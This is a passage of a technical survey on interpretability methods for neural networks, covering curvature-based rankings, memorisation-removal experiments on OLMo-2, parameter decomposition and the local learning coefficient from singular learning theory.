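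A small example shows why we cannot find such features from averages like A and B. Suppose a layer with two dimensions holds three features, represented by vectors of length one at angles of 120 degrees. Each is active on 1% of inputs, always alone. The average of aaᵀ is then 0.015 times the identity matrix, so the activations vary equally in every direction. If the next layer is equally sensitive to all three features, B is also a multiple of the identity. Any pair of perpendicular directions can then serve as the eigenvectors of A and B, so neither matrix identifies the three features. We could still find them by looking at individual inputs, because every nonzero activation vector points in one of three directions.

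This makes superposition a plausible explanation, but the experiments don't rule out others. The method also assumes that most of the network's redundancy comes from linear dependences among activations and gradients, and the Jacobians for GPT2-small were computed from few sequences. The authors found sparse autoencoder features easier to interpret than their own method's features, which fits their explanation.

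A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. The dictionary has many more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can represent features in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that these directions, called latents, are only candidates for the features the original network uses until further evidence shows that they match.

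Ordinary sparse autoencoders share the main weakness of principal components, since they learn from activations alone and ignore how later layers use them. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) argue that this biases them against features with small activations but a strong influence on the output. Their gradient sparse autoencoder uses the gradients of latents as well as their values to choose the few it keeps for each input. Suppose we can keep only one of two latents. The first has a value of 3 and a gradient of 0.1, and the second has a value of 0.5 and a gradient of 4. Ranking by value keeps the first, but ranking by value times gradient keeps the second, because its product is 2 and the first's is only 0.3. Olmo and colleagues report that, for the same number of active latents, their reconstructions preserve the network's performance better. They also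 report that their latents are on average more effective for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses the other aim of the local interaction basis, sparse interactions. It describes a pair of autoencoders, one for the input of an MLP and one for its output, trained to make both their latents and the Jacobian between them sparse. This is computationally feasible because latents that are inactive on a given input contribute nothing to the Jacobian. With 32 active latents on each side, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries can be nonzero, however large the dictionaries are.

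Both methods still use a feature's effect on later computation to help determine which features to look for, but they no longer limit the number of features. They also consider that effect one input at a time. A gradient sparse autoencoder can select a latent on the few inputs where it matters, whereas the local interaction basis ranks each direction by its average effect over all the data.

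## Averaged curvature and rarely used mechanisms

A ranking by average effect is reliable only if the average represents every input, which was premise 4 of the argument for the relevance criterion. Suppose we measure the curvature along two directions on each of 1,000 inputs. The first direction has a curvature of 1 on every input, so its average is 1. The second has a curvature of 100 on one input and zero on the other 999, so its average is 0.1. The averaged Hessian ranks the second direction below the first, even though the second is a hundred times stiffer on that one input and largely determines the output there.

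If a mechanism has curvature λ on a fraction p of inputs and none on the rest, its average curvature is pλ. K-FAC can make the curvature of a rarely used mechanism look even smaller, because it averages activations and gradients separately. If both are constant in size on those inputs and zero on the rest, the K-FAC estimate is p²λ. In the example, K-FAC would give the second direction a curvature of 0.0001 instead of 0.1.

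### Sharp on one example, flat on average

Several studies have found that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sharply curved. If a network recognises an image only by its exact details, a small change to the weights can be enough to lose the label. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) argues that memorisation is still at the sloppy end of the spectrum when we average curvature over a dataset, because each memorised example is sharp in a different direction.

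Suppose 900 inputs rely on one shared direction, with a curvature of 1 on each input. The network has memorised another 100 inputs, each through its own perpendicular direction with a curvature of 100 on that input. Averaged over all 1,000 inputs, the shared direction has a curvature of 0.9 and each memorised direction has 0.1. Each memorised direction therefore ranks below the shared one, even though together their curvatures add up to 10, about eleven times the shared direction's.

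Averaging the Fisher matrix over many examples dilutes the curvature along each example's sharp directions. If the directions for different examples are roughly perpendicular, averaging over N examples divides the curvature of each by about N. Bernstein and colleagues, whose classifiers memorised images of random noise, give this account. It is more accurate than that of Merullo and colleagues, who write that the sharp directions largely cancel in the average. A Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so one example's curvature cannot offset another's.

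### Removing the low end of a language model's spectrum

Merullo and colleagues tested their idea on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with publicly available training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens of it, produced the next 48 exactly. They computed the K-FAC matrices A and B for the model's MLP weights from about 20 million tokens of training text. They drew the labels for the gradients from the model's predictions, so the result approximates the true Fisher matrix rather than the empirical one.

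The group ranked the K-FAC eigenvectors, which are weight components of the form uvᵀ, by the product of their eigenvalues in A and B. They then compared activations along different parts of the ranking for memorised and ordinary text. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, activations along the bottom half of the ranking were on average 23.1% larger for memorised text. Along the top tenth, they were 26% larger for ordinary text, and the bands in between followed the same trend. The singular vectors of the weight matrices, which we can compute without any data, showed no such trend.

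These differences are modest, since both kinds of text activate both ends of the spectrum. To find out whether recitation depends on the low end, the group removed it:

1. Write a weight matrix W as a sum of its components, Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where the coefficient Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ measures how much of each component W contains.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the eigenvalue products, until they reach 60% of the total for all components.
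3. Set Cᵢⱼ to zero for the remaining components and rebuild the matrix.

They did this to two of the three MLP weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The procedure applies the relevance criterion almost literally, because it keeps or removes a component according to its curvature alone. The saliency formula would also use the size of Cᵢⱼ.

| Test | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
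| Memorised training text recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Memorised quotations completed exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with a source to read | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
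| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

Perplexity on ordinary text (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the model had become somewhat worse at predicting text in general, but its losses on particular tasks were very uneven.

The damage to arithmetic was quite specific. In one problem, the edited model, like the original, correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics section of a harder test, MMLU-Pro, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science stayed at about 26%. The gains in logic may be due to chance. Scores on the Boolean test change in steps of 0.4 percentage points, which implies 250 questions, so the gain is only 12 more correct answers.

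Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the rarest kinds, such as a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78% of its original value. We would expect this if rarely used facts depend on directions with low average curvature. But the ordering by frequency is approximate, because it came from an earlier model with different training data.

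#### Images with random labels

The group also trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on a dataset in which 10% of the images had been given random labels. They edited the first and last layers of one model, this time keeping 75% of the curvature. After the edit, the model gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of the mislabelled images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

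In this case, removing low-curvature directions improved the classifier, although those directions had determined its output on most of the mislabelled images. A direction can therefore matter to what a network computes even if removing it makes the network better.

#### Is curvature the right ranking?

The recitation results alone do not show that it is. Merullo and colleagues also tried deleting the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, which uses neither activations nor gradients. On OLMo-2 7B, this reduced exact recitation to 3.0% for training text and 17.5% for quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5, about as good as the K-FAC edit. They suggest that the singular vectors may happen to line up with the curvature, but they did not test this directly.

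K-FAC had a clearer advantage in two other tests. On a one-billion-parameter version of the model, the K-FAC edit left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for the singular-value edit. On the vision transformer, the K-FAC edit recovered 66.5% of the true labels, compared with 58.9% for the singular-value edit. Both methods needed examples of memorised data to choose which layers to edit, so neither worked entirely without labels.

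### Rarely used is not unused

These experiments support the idea that an averaged spectrum separates general-purpose directions from specialised ones, but they also show that the model can still use a direction with low average curvature. Removing only low-curvature components from six of the model's weight matrices reduced its score on school mathematics by a third. An explanation of the model that discarded those components as irrelevant would leave out part of how it does arithmetic.

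Rarity may not fully explain the damage. By the saliency formula, removing a sloppy component can do a lot of damage because its coefficient is large, even if every input uses it a little. The results for rare facts support rarity as an explanation, as does the finding that arithmetic problems activate the low end of the spectrum more strongly than ordinary text does. Computing A and B from arithmetic problems alone would test this more directly. If rarity explains the damage, the components needed for arithmetic should then move up the ranking.

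We also don't know what the low-curvature components contain. Merullo and colleagues point out that they could hold memorised sums or precise machinery for calculation that ordinary text seldom needs. In the second case, the low end would include some of the more sophisticated parts of the model. The group also warns that its estimates of the smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unreliable, and that further training of the edited model may bring recitation back.

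### How many inputs contribute to a direction

An eigenvalue does not tell us whether many inputs contribute to it a little or a few contribute a lot. Bernstein and colleagues measure this with a participation ratio. If cᵢ is the curvature along an eigenvector for input i alone, the ratio for n inputs is

(Σcᵢ)² / (n Σcᵢ²).

In the example at the start of this section, the ratio is 1,000²/(1,000 × 1,000) = 1 for the first direction and 100²/(1,000 × 100²) = 0.001 for the second. Reporting this ratio next to each eigenvalue would help us spot sloppy directions that may be important to a few inputs.

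In the first layer of the classifier trained with noise images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the top of the spectrum to the bottom. Ordinary images contributed most of the curvature at the top, and noise images mainly contributed at the bottom. The ratio was less informative for the classifier trained with some wrong labels. Correctly labelled and mislabelled images contributed in the same proportion throughout the spectrum, probably because a mislabelled photograph has the same visible features as any other.

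#### Removing one image's directions

Bernstein and colleagues also computed the Fisher matrix for a single image and removed the weights' components along its top eigenvectors. With ten classes, this matrix has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. Removing nine directions for an ordinary image barely affected other images, and accuracy on a sample of ordinary training images fell from 100% to 99.8%.

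Removing nine directions for a noise image left accuracy on the ordinary training images at 100%, but accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell to 75.6%. Different noise images must therefore share some directions. The idea that each memorised example has its own perpendicular direction helps explain the averaged spectrum but is too simple for this network.

#### Useful signals among the noise

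Bernstein and colleagues use a linear model to show how an eigenvalue cutoff can also remove weak but useful signals. Each input has r informative features and d random ones, which they call a barcode because it identifies the input but carries no information about its label. Some of the training labels are wrong, and a least-squares fit to n inputs uses the barcode to fit these errors. Deleting the barcode's weights afterwards lowers the expected squared error on new, correctly labelled data by

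σ² × d/(n − r − d − 1),

where σ² is the total variance of the label noise. With 1,000 inputs, nine informative features and 198 random ones, the factor is 198/792, so the improvement is a quarter of the noise variance.

This calculation assumes we know which features make up the barcode. If we have only the eigenvectors, an informative feature separates from the barcode when its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)), where each barcode feature has variance 1. In the example, this threshold is about 1.45. Below the threshold, the eigenvectors mix the feature with the barcode, so any cutoff removes some of both. Keeping every direction works best when few labels are wrong, but an intermediate cutoff is best when more are wrong.

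### A separate Fisher matrix for each input

An average can hide which directions individual inputs depend on. This is true of the Fisher matrix, as it was for A and B in the example of three features in two dimensions. Two inputs that each depend on a different weight can give the same average as two inputs that depend on the sum and the difference of those weights, so we need each input's own matrix to tell the cases apart.

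Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, therefore compute a Fisher matrix Fᵢ for every input i. They then look for vectors h₁, h₂ and so on, shared by all the inputs, and coefficients sᵢⱼ specific to each input, such that

Fᵢ ≈ sᵢ₁h₁h₁ᵀ + sᵢ₂h₂h₂ᵀ + ….

The vectors hⱼ take the place of eigenvectors. They need not be perpendicular, and a vector can have a large coefficient on a few inputs and zero on the rest. The coefficients cannot be negative, so the approximation has no negative curvature. Matena and Raffel also rescale every Fᵢ to the same overall size before fitting, because a few atypical inputs with large matrices would otherwise dominate the result.

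They applied the method to SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, for which a single Fisher matrix would have about 10¹⁷ entries. To avoid storing such matrices, they kept a few gradient vectors per input and compressed each to between 8,000 and 16,200 numbers with a random projection, which approximately preserves dot products. They fitted the vectors hⱼ in this compressed space, then recovered the corresponding directions in parameter space with compressed sensing, which works if most entries of the original vector are close to zero.

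Matena and Raffel report that many components match recognisable heuristics for processing text. Moving the weights along a component's recovered direction selectively disrupted that component's role, which is evidence that the model uses the component. The method also handled predictions with several contributing factors better than sparse autoencoders or gradient clustering, which assigns each input to only one group.

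The number of components limits how rare a mechanism the method can find. Across four tasks, Matena and Raffel used one component for every 46 to 117 inputs. The fit minimises the total error over all inputs, so it is unlikely to include a component that helps with only one input. The components also depend on the same quadratic approximation as ordinary eigenvectors, so a large coefficient predicts the effect of a small change in the weights better than the effect of removal.

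### Sparse directions for gradients

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, use gradients instead of curvature. The behavioural loss has zero gradient at the original parameters, so they compare the network's output on each input with its output on another random input. The gradient of this difference shows which parameter changes would move the first output towards or away from the second.

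They then learn a set of directions in parameter space, called subnetworks, from which they can rebuild these gradients. In each batch they keep only the largest 10% of the coefficients, so most gradients have to be rebuilt from a few subnetworks. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder trained on gradients instead of activations. Subnetworks take the place of eigenvectors, and a subnetwork matters if it helps to rebuild the gradients for some of the inputs, whatever its rank within the average.

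The first test was a toy network that stores five features in a two-dimensional layer, where any basis could give at most two directions. The method found five subnetworks, one per feature, and moving the weights along one of them mainly changed the outputs on inputs containing that feature. The reconstruction error, defined as the length of the mismatch divided by the length of the gradient, was 19%. The paper attributes this error to interference between features that appear together. In a larger toy network with ten inputs and overlapping subnetworks, the error was 6.4%.

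The method did less well on a network that squares each of its five inputs. It found a subnetwork for each input, but with an error of 32%. This is partly because, with five subnetworks, keeping 10% of the coefficients allows only half a subnetwork per data point on average.

A decomposition with a lower reconstruction error can be harder to interpret. Decomposing an attention block from a small language model trained on children's stories into 100 subnetworks left an error of 40%, but many of the subnetworks were easy to recognise. One affected the word after "Once upon", and another the word after "Thank". For a block from an image classifier, the error was only 23%, but the subnetworks were harder to interpret.

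Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on gradients being a good guide to larger changes, which may not be true of every mechanism. They also ask how to handle a circuit that every input uses. Averaged curvature would rank such a circuit near the top, but a method that looks for sparsely used directions could overlook it or split it up. Replacing the average with sparsity may therefore remove the bias against rare mechanisms but introduce a bias against universal ones.

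### Dividing up the weights themselves

Eigenvectors and subnetworks are directions in which we can change the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which instead divides the weights into components that add up to the original network. Each component has one entry for every parameter in the network, so it can spread across several layers. We can remove a component by subtracting it from the weights, which has a clearer meaning than setting the network's position along an eigenvector to zero.

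Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in one such component. Changing the component changes the output on inputs that require this fact, but we should be able to remove it on all other inputs without any effect. This is close to our definition of mechanistic importance, by which a component matters if changing it changes the output on at least some inputs.

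Training looks for components with three properties:

- **Faithfulness.** The components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality.** Only a few components are needed for any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, adds together those with the largest estimates, and trains this smaller network to match the original output.
- **Simplicity.** Each component uses few layers, and its weight matrices have low rank.

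On the toy network with five features in two dimensions, the method found one component per feature. The components had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true weights but were about 11% too short. On a harder network that computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, the method found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second function.

The method takes a lot of memory and compute because every component is as large as the network. Dividing a network with seven billion parameters into 100 components would mean training 700 billion numbers. The method also requires a good guess at how many components the network needs for each input, and its gradient estimates can be wrong. For example, if an attention head already gives almost all its weight to one position, small changes to the head may not affect the output even though removing the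 head would.

#### Testing removal directly

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses these problems with much smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices uvᵀ. K-FAC eigenvectors have the same form, but these pieces don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Storing one piece of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

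For each input, a small trained function gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the network's output to stay the same. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with g = 0 can be at any strength from zero to full, so the output must stay the same when the piece is partly or completely removed, in many random combinations with other pieces. A penalty on g pushes it towards zero for pieces that can be reduced without changing the output.

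This largely removes the disadvantage of being rare. Suppose a network needs a piece on a fraction p of inputs. Giving the piece a high importance on those inputs increases the penalty but avoids an error. Averaged over the data, the added penalty and the avoided error are both proportional to p, so whether the piece counts as important does not depend on p. With an eigenvalue cutoff, by contrast, any mechanism falls below the cutoff if it is rare enough. Rarity still matters in practice, because training has to include the relevant inputs often enough to learn from them.

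The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks from the earlier study, and in two harder ones on which attribution-based decomposition struggled. Bushnaq and colleagues had not yet applied it to a language model. They note that the method splits a mechanism into several pieces if it has a higher rank or spans several layers. They could group these pieces by hand in toy networks because they knew the answer, but doing so in a real network would require an automatic method.

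Later work keeps the rank-one pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares its method to a singular value decomposition that can have more pieces than the matrix's rank and groups parts of the matrix that have similar effects on later computation. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a piece uvᵀ reads the input along v and writes to the output along u. Its contribution at each token is g(v·x)u, where x is the incoming activation vector and g is the piece's importance at that token. Because g is part of the mechanism's description, a complete description of a piece includes the tokens on which the network uses it.

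## Degenerate points, where curvature stops tracking what matters

Studying inputs one at a time does not help if the quadratic approximation is misleading. Premise 5 of the argument for the relevance criterion was that this approximation captures how the loss changes, even where the curvature is zero. At a degenerate point, the approximation predicts no change along some directions, so any change along them comes from higher-order terms.

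### Three small cases

#### A quartic direction

Suppose the loss near a minimum is w⁴ + 0.005v². At the minimum, the curvature is zero along w and 0.01 along v, so ranking the directions by curvature puts w last. This order is correct for steps shorter than about 0.07. But a step of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.0625 along w, 50 times the increase of 0.00125 along v. If removing a component means moving that far, ranking by curvature gives the wrong order.

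Plotting the loss along a random direction would probably not reveal the problem. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that such plots usually look quadratic. A random direction almost always has a component along some direction with positive curvature, and close to the minimum that component dominates the change in loss.

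#### An unused unit

The network f(x) = w₁w₂x has a degenerate point at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the two weights lead into and out of a hidden unit that does nothing. Strong weight decay can produce such a unit, as it did in Ersoy and colleagues' two-product model. If the mean of x² is 1, the behavioural loss is w₁²w₂², whose second derivatives are all zero at the origin. The Hessian therefore has rank 0 there, which suggests that we can vary both weights freely.

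We can give either weight any value without changing the output, as long as the other stays at zero. If we set both to 1, however, the output changes from 0 to x. The settings that preserve the function therefore form a cross, with one weight equal to zero along each arm.

The relevance criterion correctly classifies the unit as irrelevant, since deleting it changes nothing. However, the two zero eigenvalues don't guarantee that the network's behaviour will stay the same if both weights change.

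#### Shared work

Now let f(x) = (u + v)x with a target of x and the same inputs, so that the loss is ½(u + v − 1)². As we saw with the behavioural loss, moving weight from u to v leaves this network's output unchanged, so the network computes the same function at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The Hessian also has the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at both points, because every entry is 1 everywhere. Yet setting u to zero raises the loss by 0.5 at (1, 0) and by 0.125 at (0.5, 0.5).

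The difference comes from the network's position along the flat direction, which determines how much u and v each contribute. Higher-order terms cannot explain it, because this loss is exactly quadratic. The saliency formula ½hθ² gives the correct increase in loss from removing a weight in both cases because it includes the weight's value as well as its curvature.

### Measuring degeneracy by volume

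The quartic direction and the unused unit both have zero curvature, so we need another measure of how much freedom they leave. Singular learning theory, developed mainly by Sumio Watanabe for statistical models with degenerate points, uses the volume of parameters with low loss. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to the neighbourhood of a single minimum θ*.

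Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is less than ε above the loss at θ*. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows

V(ε) ≈ C εᵏ (log 1/ε)ᵐ⁻¹,

where C is a constant and k is the local learning coefficient. The number m, called the multiplicity, is a positive integer. When it is 1, the logarithm drops out. A more degenerate minimum has a smaller k, because more of the volume remains as we tighten the limit on the loss.

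For one weight with loss w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so the volume is 2√ε and k = ½. With d weights that all have positive curvature, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so k = d/2. The curvatures affect only the constant C.

w⁴ stays below ε when w is within ε^¼ of zero, so k = ¼. A quartic direction adds half as much to k as a quadratic one, and a free direction adds nothing.

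The unused unit takes slightly more work. If we restrict both weights to between −1 and 1, the loss w₁²w₂² is below ε wherever |w₁w₂| < √ε. The area of this region is

V(ε) = 2√ε (2 + log 1/ε).

So k = ½ and m = 2. The exponent is the same as for one quadratic direction and one free direction, which is consistent with our being able to move along only one of the two free directions at a time. The logarithm comes from the extra volume near the point where the arms of the cross meet.

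| Loss | Half the Hessian rank | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ free | ½ | ½ |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 0 | ½ |
| w₁²w₂² | 0 | ½ |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | ¼ |

Half the Hessian rank equals the coefficient in the first two rows, where every direction is either quadratic or free. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the two can differ when some directions are quartic or when the zero-loss settings cross. The Hessian is zero in the last three rows, so we cannot tell these cases apart with any statistic computed from it.

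Lau and colleagues also interpret the coefficient as roughly the number of extra bits we need to specify the parameters when we halve the allowed loss ε. A quadratic direction needs half a bit, because halving ε divides the allowed range by √2, and a quartic direction needs a quarter of a bit.

They prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates do not affect the coefficient, which removes premise 2's problem with units of distance. In the network f(x) = abx, for example, the stiff eigenvalue was 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), but the coefficient is ½ at both. However, the coefficient doesn't rank directions by stiffness, since a direction with curvature 100 and one with curvature 0.0001 each contribute ½.

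The coefficient also depends on how large a region we consider. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that the coefficient of a region is the smallest of the local coefficients inside it, so enlarging the region can lower the coefficient but never raise it. With the loss w₁²w₂⁴, a small ball around (0, 0.5) has a coefficient of ½. Once its radius exceeds 0.5, the ball contains the origin and the coefficient falls to ¼.

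### Estimating the coefficient

We cannot measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues sample parameters near θ* instead. They draw each θ with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ*‖²),

where L is the average loss on n training examples. The number β is usually 1/log n, and γ sets the strength of a pull towards θ*. The estimate is then

k̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled parameters − loss at θ*).

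We can see why this works if we ignore the pull and the logarithmic factor. If the volume grows as εᵏ, a sampled parameter's loss exceeds the minimum by an amount that follows a gamma distribution with mean k/(nβ), so multiplying that mean by nβ gives k. If the minimum is very degenerate, the sampler can move far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a procedure that resembles training. Each step moves the parameters downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards θ*, and adds random noise. Hoogland and colleagues show that the estimate can diverge if the gradient term is too large, or fail to converge if the steps are too small. If the pull is too weak, the sampler may escape to a better minimum.

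Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, whose true coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate, even at minima found by ordinary training. We rarely know the true value for other networks, so on ResNet18, an image classifier, they only compared estimates between training runs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates and better accuracy on new images.

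### When a network is only nearly degenerate

Perhaps few trained networks sit at an exactly degenerate point. In Kühn and Rosenow's small ReLU network, for example, most of the near-zero eigenvalues were positive. One could therefore defend premise 5 by arguing that exactly quartic directions have little practical importance and that it is enough to know the curvature is small and positive.

We can test this defence on the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The curvature at zero is 2c², so the point is not degenerate, but the quartic term is larger than the quadratic term whenever |w| > c. With c = 0.1, the quadratic approximation predicts that a step of 0.5 will raise the loss by 0.0025. The actual rise is 0.065, 26 times as much. Making c smaller shortens the range over which the approximation works, so the premise also fails at nearly degenerate points.

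Nearly quartic directions are also a problem for the local learning coefficient. As ε approaches zero, the quadratic term eventually dominates, so k = ½ for any nonzero c, and the exact coefficient treats a nearly quartic direction like an ordinary quadratic one.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest measuring the coefficient at a chosen loss scale instead of taking the limit. Their version, k(ε), is the slope of log V(ε) against log ε. When ε is large, the quartic term bounds w, the volume is about twice the fourth root of ε, and k(ε) is about ¼. When ε is small, w can reach about √ε/c, the volume is about 2√ε/c, and k(ε) is about ½.

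The change happens where the two terms are equal. At |w| = c each term equals c⁴, so the crossover is at a loss of order c⁴. Bushnaq and colleagues print the fourth root of c instead, which is a slip. For c = 0.1 the fourth root is 0.56, while c⁴ is 0.0001, and the exact slopes confirm that the change happens near the smaller value:

| Allowed rise in loss ε | k(ε) for c = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.495 |
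| 0.0001 | 0.362 |
| 0.01 | 0.262 |
| 0.56 | 0.252 |

Bushnaq and colleagues define a network's effective parameter count as 2k(ε), computed with the behavioural loss. They conjecture that this is the number of parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour without redundancy, up to errors of size ε.

Units of distance matter again when we measure the coefficient at a finite scale. Suppose one direction has a loss of 0.0001w² and we consider weights between −1 and 1. The loss never exceeds 0.0001, so this direction contributes nothing at any larger ε. If we rescale the weight so that the loss becomes 0.01w² and keep the same limits, the direction contributes at any ε below 0.01. The exact coefficient is the same in both cases.

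Sampling estimates depend on scale too, because of the pull towards θ*. For a direction with curvature h, the average contribution to the estimate is

½ × nβh/(nβh + γ).

With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 10 contributes 0.495, one with curvature 0.1 contributes 0.25, and one with curvature 0.001 contributes 0.005. In the exact definition, each contributes ½. An estimated coefficient can therefore fall because some curvatures shrink, even if no direction becomes quartic or free.

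The scale can be quite coarse in practice. Hoogland and colleagues replaced n/log n with m/log m, where m is the batch size. For their language model, m/log m is about 22, so an estimate of 22 would mean that the sampled networks had an average loss 1 higher than the original. By comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues considered a rise of 0.1 fairly large in GPT2-small.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) extends the fixed-tolerance idea by estimating the local volume itself. This approach can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions instead of the loss, so the network doesn't have to be at a minimum. It also needs far fewer samples than the Langevin method.

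### Stages in the training of transformers

To test whether degeneracy is informative about real computation, Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimated coefficient while training two small transformers. One was a language model with about three million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression, the same hidden-rule task that Bernstein and colleagues' small transformer learned.

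They had a theoretical reason to expect stages. In Bayesian learning with n examples, a region of parameter space becomes more probable as

nL + k log n

becomes smaller, where L is the region's lowest loss and k is its coefficient. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a coefficient 10 higher. The simpler region wins until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, which happens at about 9,100 examples. The more accurate region then takes over quite suddenly. Neural networks don't train by Bayesian updating, so Hoogland and colleagues use this only as an analogy.

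They marked a stage boundary wherever the estimated coefficient levelled off, and then looked for changes in what the model did. The language model's stages matched recognisable steps:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
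| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |

An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict whatever followed it last time. These heads let the model use repeated patterns, so its predictions improved more as a text went on. The researchers found no significant change after step 17,000.

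The regression model learned to use the examples in its input between steps 1,000 and 40,000. Over the next 280,000 steps, its estimated coefficient dropped sharply. In the same period, many of the weights that scale its activations before the output layer went to zero, which made the output insensitive to other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the drop. The effect resembles that of the unused unit, where a weight stops mattering once the weight after it is zero.

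For the regression model, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues and its largest eigenvalues revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. Curvature began falling at about step 20,000, while the coefficient was still rising. The two later fell together, but curvature began rising again at about step 120,000. The proposed explanation is that the stiffest directions dominate these Hessian measures, while the coefficient depends on the many less stiff ones.

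This is reasonable evidence that the stiff end of the spectrum misses some of what happens in training. But the researchers used the coefficient to define the boundaries between stages, which gave it an advantage in the comparison. Two of the four boundaries were also clearly visible in the loss. The researchers did not track the number of small Hessian eigenvalues, so we don't know whether the rest of the spectrum would have shown the same stages. The coefficient estimates depend on small curvatures as well as higher-order terms, so the results don't show that second-order information was insufficient.

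### Coefficients for single attention heads

A coefficient for the whole network does not show which part has changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore vary only one attention head's weights and hold the rest of the network fixed. They can also compute the loss on a chosen kind of data. They apply this method to the same type of two-layer language model.

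Heads with similar functions had similar coefficient curves over training, and automatic clustering of the curves recovered the types of head. Induction heads ended with low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many multigrams (common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps) ended with high ones. In the second layer, the coefficient was higher for heads that had memorised more multigrams.

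Two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text at the end of training, but on computer code one had a clearly higher coefficient than the other. When the researchers ablated that head, the predictions that worsened most involved punctuation and special characters, which is consistent with the head specialising in code. Averaging over ordinary text had hidden this difference, much as averaging curvature can hide a rarely used mechanism.

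The method also helped find a new circuit. Wang and colleagues measured how much each head's weights mattered for simple multigrams at different times in training. The coefficients suggested that some first-layer heads had stopped storing multigrams and begun to support heads in the second layer. Ablations supported this for a second-layer head that matches brackets. Late in training, that head relied on the first-layer heads for nested brackets but hardly at all for unnested ones.

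Wang and colleagues accept that they cannot verify the size of their estimates for transformers, and trust only their order. They also needed the whole training curve, not just the final values, to identify the clusters with confidence.

These results suggest that the coefficient measures how much detail a component stores, not how much the network depends on it. An induction head follows a simple rule and has a low coefficient, but the model needs induction heads to use repeated patterns. Removing the heads with the lowest coefficients might therefore remove the most useful mechanism in the model.

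Holding the other weights fixed also affects the result. In the unused unit, each weight has a coefficient of 0 on its own, because the other weight is zero, but together they have a coefficient of ½. In the network f(x) = (u + v)x, u and v each have a coefficient of ½ on their own and still only ½ together. We therefore cannot add the coefficients of separate heads to find how much of the network's complexity each one accounts for.

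### How Hessian rank bounds the coefficient

The Hessian rank was at most twice the coefficient in every row of the table of small examples. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove that this bound holds at any local minimum of the expected loss if the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point.

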